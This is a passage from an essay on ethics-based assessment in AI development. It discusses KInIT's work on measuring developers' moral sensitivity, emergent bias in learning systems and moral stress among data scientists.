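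Podroužek has no known published position on catastrophic risk or frontier models. In April 2023 he gave the Slovak news site SME a video interview about the threats of AI. KInIT's *Juraj Podroužek on The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists its topics as the main problems of AI at the time, transparency, trustworthy AI, European legislation and the environment. He came closer to the subject of catastrophic risk two years earlier, in remarks to the newspaper Denník N that appear in KInIT's *It is a problem if we do not understand how AI works* (2021). He described a widespread view in the EU that only systems we understand should make decisions affecting human life and fundamental rights. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude much of modern AI from such decisions, but he was reporting a debate and did not develop the idea there.

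### Systems that learn after the workshop

All of this assumes that a team can build a value into a system and that the value will stay there, but neither is certain with machine learning. Umbrello and van de Poel argue that a learning system may develop features its designers never intended, and may even "disembody" the values they built into it.

They explain this with an imaginary tax office that wants software to pick out tax returns for closer inspection. The office chooses a neural network, which uses facts such as the amount owed, the exemptions claimed and any past suspicion of fraud to give a yes or no for each return. The designers want it to be free from bias, so they first remove ethnicity from the data and then postcodes, which in many cities are a reasonably good guide to ethnicity. They also have to check that the training data is representative and, if the network learns by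 imitating experienced officials, that it does not pick up the officials' prejudices.

Even after all these steps, the network may behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody can find by inspecting the network. The risk is greatest if the office lets the network learn from its own results by feeding back which inspections uncovered fraud. Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent, because it arises from the learning, and opaque, because people may not be able to see it. They don't consider the problem hopeless. For instance, the office could train the network to select cases fairly as well as to find fraud.

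The example is invented, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It also combines two problems that need different remedies. A network may learn something unwanted during training and then stop changing, so the office can test it before anyone uses it. But if the network keeps learning in use, passing a test in January is weak evidence of how it will behave in June.

The smart-meter software could run into the second problem. Suppose a supplier lets customers correct the estimates in an app and retrains the software on their corrections. The estimates would keep improving for customers who enjoy using the app and might get worse for those who never open it. Nobody would have chosen this outcome, and participants in a workshop held before the pilot could already have recorded fairness as dealt with.

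Umbrello and van de Poel propose three changes to VSD. Designers should use principles made for AI to link broad values to technical requirements. They should distinguish promoted values from respected ones, as described above. And they should extend the process over the system's whole life, so they can watch for unintended effects and redesign the system when necessary.

The first change works in steps. In one example, designers start with the avoidance of harm, translate it into norms of privacy protection and fairness for the particular situation, and derive technical requirements from those norms. The KInIT team's countermeasures serve a similar purpose, but the team reaches them through a specific risk instead of an intermediate principle.

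The third change matters more. Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate it with Corona Datenspende, an app through which Germans could donate health data from their phones and watches during the pandemic. Designers could protect privacy in such an app technically, for example by storing data locally and deleting it after a set time. But critics of pandemic apps also feared that employers might make a voluntary app compulsory, or that users would feel falsely secure and keep less distance. Umbrello and van de Poel think designers can hardly predict such behaviour without a trial, and recommend starting very small and expanding in stages, as doctors do with new drugs. They applied their process to the app only after its release, so they did not test whether the process would have caught these problems.

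The view that design carries values still holds, at least in the weaker form that Podroužek's argument needs. Removing postcodes makes a biased result less likely, even if it cannot rule one out. But these points do change what a countermeasure has to include. For the metering software, "reduce bias" would have to become a measurement that the supplier repeats after each retraining, such as comparing the error in the estimates for customers who use the app with the error for those who do not. The register of risks would also need to state how large a gap is acceptable and who can withdraw the new version if the gap is larger.

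## How to tell whether the assessment changes developers

A supplier that checks its metering software after each retraining still needs staff who notice when the check has become too narrow. The ethicists have usually left by then, so Podroužek cares a great deal about what participants learn from a workshop. He told KInIT that a change in how people think about their work is "perhaps the most essential" result, because he sees it as the most enduring. A risk register describes a system as the team understood it at the time, but a developer who has learned to notice moral problems can add to it later without help.

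Podroužek's evidence that the assessment changes developers is anecdotal. One company told his team that it was changing a process because of a workshop, and another partner called the workshops perhaps its most important event of the year. Changing a process shows that people took one piece of advice, but they might still miss a different problem next year. The other partner valued the chance for colleagues to talk to each other and understand their product better, which a good meeting without an ethicist might also have given them. To find out whether developers have changed, somebody has to measure their moral sensitivity before and after the assessment.

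### From three stages to seven components

In *Fostering Ethical Sensitivity in AI Practitioners Through Ethics-based Assessment*, a position paper for a 2024 conference at the University of Twente, Gavornik and Podroužek argued that assessments are only meaningful if researchers find consistent ways to trace their effect on practitioners. They divided ethical sensitivity into recognising an issue, understanding the situation that creates it ("particularising") and judging what to do about it. In *Why do we do this?* (2025), Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues trace these stages to a review by Karen Boyd and Katie Shilton, who drew on 108 studies from fields such as medicine and accounting.

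Gavornik and Podroužek continued with a 2025 preprint, *Towards Moral Sensitivity in AI Practice*. That year their institute, KInIT, also started an 18-month project on moral sensitivity, human rights and language models for Slovak. According to KInIT's *SensAI*, one aim of the project is to identify measurable components of moral sensitivity so that researchers can monitor it over the long term. KInIT published the final report on this part of the project in Slovak in June 2026, as *Záverečná výskumná správa o modelovaní morálnej citlivosti tvorcov systémov AI*. The report describes "broad moral sensitivity", which has seven components, whereas a narrow definition covers little more than noticing that a moral problem exists.

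An example helps to tell the components apart. Suppose a team is building software that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, so that a clinic can book a second patient into the same slot.

1. Awareness: noticing that the situation has a moral side. A developer realises that some patients will wait longer because of a prediction about them.
2. Ascribing importance: deciding how much the problem matters. A long wait could cost someone a day's pay, so the developer raises it before the launch.
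3. Framing: working out what kind of moral problem it is. The team could treat the delays as a matter of accuracy, but if people with insecure jobs miss the most appointments, fairness is at stake too.
4. Taking others' perspectives: imagining the situation as the people in it would experience it. The team thinks about a patient who took two buses to get there, and about the receptionist who has to explain the delay.
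5. Resolving trade-offs: weighing values that conflict. Double-booking lets the clinic see more people each day but puts the delays on a few of them.
6. Foresight: anticipating later and indirect effects. A patient who waits two hours may skip the next appointment, which would make the original prediction look correct.
7. Judgement: deciding what the team should do, and why. It might suggest that the clinic use the predictions to send reminders or arrange transport instead.

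The longer list could be useful for teaching, since a team that notices problems but never thinks past the launch needs different exercises from one that notices nothing. But nobody has shown that the seven abilities on the list are separate. A developer who has imagined the bus journey, for example, has already done part of the work of framing the problem as one of fairness. According to KInIT's own report, the Short Phronesis Measure, a questionnaire on practical wisdom, started from four functions, but statistical analysis of people's answers produced ten components. Data from AI developers could change KInIT's list just as much.

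Broad moral sensitivity sounds very similar to practical wisdom, or phronesis, Aristotle's term for the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation. After comparing it with three modern models of practical wisdom, KInIT concludes that moral sensitivity is a separate and narrower competence. The Aristotelian model includes a conception of the good life and the formation of a person's whole character, while moral sensitivity concerns reasoning about AI work. Someone could handle the clinic case very well and still be a bad friend. The KInIT team also accepts that a morally sensitive developer may fail to do the right thing.

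### Why the team could not borrow an existing test

The team reviewed 29 instruments that measure moral sensitivity or related abilities in fields such as healthcare, education, accounting and engineering. Of these, 23 use vignettes, which are short scenarios with a moral dilemma or a conflict of interest. Thirteen use rating scales, 11 use interviews, and 5 use tasks in which people rate or rank arguments. The numbers add up to more than 29 because many instruments combine methods.

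Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test, a widely used test from outside technology, shows the difficulty. In one of its two stories, a doctor agrees to help a dying patient end their life. In the other, workers who suspect their firm is bugging them break into management's office to find proof. Respondents rate arguments for and against each decision, and the test measures how consistently they judge the arguments by their quality, regardless of their own opinion.

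In both stories it is clear who acts and what the immediate consequences are. But AI developers often share responsibility with data scientists and product managers, and many never meet the people their system affects. A choice that looks technical, such as which data to use or how to define success, can also involve a moral question that is easy to miss. The KInIT team therefore excludes scenarios in which one person clearly makes the decision, and it decided not to use Lind's test unchanged.

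KInIT's preferred starting point is the Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument (EERI), which Zhu and colleagues published in 2014 for engineering design teams. Respondents read a scenario from a technical project, rate the ethical questions it raises on a five-point scale and rank the top four. They then discuss their decisions, referring to existing ethical guidelines. The scenarios involve teamwork and cover both problems inside a company and effects on society. KInIT lists six of the seven components as largely covered by EERI, leaving out foresight.

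Missing foresight would be a significant gap, because the same report describes late and indirect consequences as typical of AI development. But it is not certain that EERI misses it. The team compared the 29 instruments with six components of moral sensitivity, although the report elsewhere names seven. If foresight was the one left out, the team may never have looked for it.

### The proposed measurement

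The KInIT team proposes a four-step measurement that combines parts of several instruments. First, respondents read a realistic scenario about developing or using an AI system. For the clinic, it might mention that the product manager wants to launch this month and that the hospital has already promised shorter waiting lists. The scenario should leave room for different interpretations, because it is not meant to test knowledge of ethical principles or the law.

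Respondents then identify whatever they consider ethically relevant, including who is affected, how the system could help or harm them, and which values are involved. The team wants to pay special attention to people the scenario does not mention, such as a daughter who takes time off work to drive her father to the clinic. This step should capture awareness, framing, foresight and the ability to take others' perspectives, so it would fill the apparent gap in EERI.

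Respondents then rate how important each of these points is and pick the ones that matter most for the decision. The researchers want to see how people assign importance, resolve trade-offs and reach a judgement, rather than whether they give a correct answer.

The measurement ends with a group discussion or an individual interview about the reasons behind the answers. Two developers may both rank delays first, one because they are unfair to poorer patients and the other because they will lead to complaints. This difference would show up only in the discussion or interview.

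The design is sensible, but it could overestimate how much developers notice by themselves. Asking them to list the ethically relevant features of a scenario tells them that it has some, and nobody gives them that hint at work. The Short Phronesis Measure partly avoids this problem because respondents first judge whether a situation has any moral bearing at all. The KInIT team could add the same step and include a few scenarios with little or no moral bearing.

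Scoring is harder because, if there is no correct answer, the researchers need some other way to decide that a developer has improved. Counting the affected groups that a respondent names would be easy, but it would reward the long lists that developers would produce out of habit just after a workshop on stakeholders. Independent raters could instead judge the quality of the reasoning without knowing whether an answer came from before or after the workshop. The proposal does not include either kind of scoring rule.

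The team also warns that researchers cannot expect single items from an existing test to work outside it, because each test has its own internal logic. The team's proposal combines elements of several tests, so it cannot rely on the evidence for those tests and will need separate validation.

KInIT presents the measurement as a basis for future empirical research, and nobody has yet shown that it works on AI developers. KInIT's *Správa o výsledkoch komunikácie, diseminácie a využitia výsledkov projektu* (2026) lists four articles and six talks or courses from the project. One article, which Podroužek and three colleagues prepared for *Science and Engineering Ethics*, develops the comparison with practical wisdom. Judging by their titles, none of these reports a trial of the measurement, and no later trial appears to be public.

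A useful trial would test developers before the workshops, straight afterwards and again after perhaps six months, since Podroužek's claim is about lasting change. Each test would need a different scenario of similar difficulty, because people remember the ones they have seen. The trial would also need a second group of developers who worked through a checklist without an ethicist. Otherwise, any improvement might come just from spending several hours on ethics, and the case for putting ethicists inside the team would be no stronger. Some of the SensAI researchers have worked on a version of Lind's test for Slovak medical students that can be used to track how their moral competence develops during their studies, and that experience would help.

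### Noticing a problem without the power to fix it

Studies from outside KInIT give some idea of what such a trial might find. Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe (2025), in *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI*, describe a session at a Dutch bank that uses AI to look for fraud and terrorist financing. Seven employees, four of them data scientists, spent about two and a half hours discussing how far they wanted a machine to go in tracking down crime. A professional facilitator had them choose a real experience from one participant's work, question that person about the facts, and then each say what they would have felt, thought and done in that situation.

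They chose the story of a legal specialist who had once taken a call from a customer with a frozen account. The customer had an Arabic surname and had donated to an Islamic foundation. Procedure required the employee to say that the freeze was related to terrorism and transfer the call at once. The employee felt this was wrong and asked a manager, who insisted on the procedure. The customer turned out to have done nothing wrong.

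After hearing the story, one data scientist would have accepted the need for an investigation and felt less bad about the call, while another would have lost confidence in the system and wanted to know how often it was wrong. Wilders and colleagues conclude that the dialogue cultivates virtues such as justice, care and practical wisdom, but their evidence is not enough to show this. They held one session, recorded it only in written minutes, and did not measure anything before or after it. The researchers identified the virtues in the minutes; the participants did not name them. The study shows that bank staff can reason carefully about a moral problem with good facilitation, but not that they became better at it.

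Another difficulty is that the employee in the story already had the sensitivity that a workshop is supposed to develop. They noticed the problem, saw the customer's side and tried to do something, but it made no difference.

Rattay and colleagues found something similar in a large European city that had developed its own ethics toolkit. The toolkit's workshops resemble the KInIT procedure: a team states what its project is for, relates it to the city's values, scores itself, lists the risks and plans responses. One researcher worked alongside the city's technical staff for five weeks and followed their meetings online for longer. They focus on a team that kept using the toolkit after its training.

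One team built a model that measured the width of pavements to help people in wheelchairs. The team then realised that the city could use the same model to fine people for badly parked bicycles or misplaced flowerpots, even where these were in nobody's way, and took extra care to make this potential for misuse known. After the project, one analyst started moving bicycles that blocked the pavement. In some ways this is the result Podroužek hopes for. Nobody measured the team's ethical sensitivity, but people were clearly noticing problems outside the workshop.

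They were also anxious and frustrated, and kept asking the researcher what they were doing wrong. Rattay and colleagues call this moral stress, the unease of people unsure whether they can meet their moral obligations. It especially affected the data scientist in charge of following up the workshops, who turned ideas from them into items on the team's ordinary task list. She said the title "Ethics Owner" felt heavy. Senior management wanted an internal version of ChatGPT, and the team repeatedly asked whom it was for and why they were building it. But the stress, as the researchers put it, "has nowhere to go", because a manager would make the final decision.

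Rattay and colleagues regard moral stress as a sign of growth rather than failure. This may be true of the team they followed, but a bad workshop could also cause stress, so stress is poor evidence that a workshop has worked. They also cite research on nurses and managers in which people with unaddressed moral stress avoided morally difficult situations or left their jobs. If developers respond similarly, a workshop could raise their sensitivity for a few months and then lower it, and a test on the workshop's last day would not detect the drop. The study followed one unusually committed and supportive team, and a less supportive team might well cope worse.

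Ruster's literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists the power to act and organisational culture among four common barriers to responsible AI, so the city is not an isolated case. KInIT's report lists time pressure, business goals, hierarchy, limited resources and clients' demands among the things that shape how developers see and handle ethical problems. It cites research concluding that these problems are hard to understand without considering the power relations in a company. The proposed scenarios would therefore include organisational constraints. A developer's answer to a scenario shows how they reason about pressure, but it can't show whether their own manager would listen to them.

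Greater sensitivity helps most when developers control the thing that needs to change. The data scientist in the city could add a second type of user, with more complicated accessibility needs, to the plans for a route-planning app, but she could not decide whether the city should have its own chatbot. A developer who raises a concern about a decision like that still gives managers information they might otherwise lack. This has some value, but if the managers are free to ignore the concern, it is much less than the benefit Podroužek argues for.

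Who attends the workshop could make a difference. Wilders and colleagues suggest leaving senior managers out of early sessions so that junior staff speak more freely, whereas KInIT sometimes includes a company's leadership. A company could get the benefits of both by holding the first session without managers and then presenting the results to someone who can approve changes. That person should have to answer each concern by a set date and give reasons for any refusal.

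A trial could also track what happens to developers' concerns. Researchers would record what participants noticed, which concerns they raised with a manager, and what the company changed as a result. If developers noticed more after the workshops but the company changed nothing, more training would not solve the problem.
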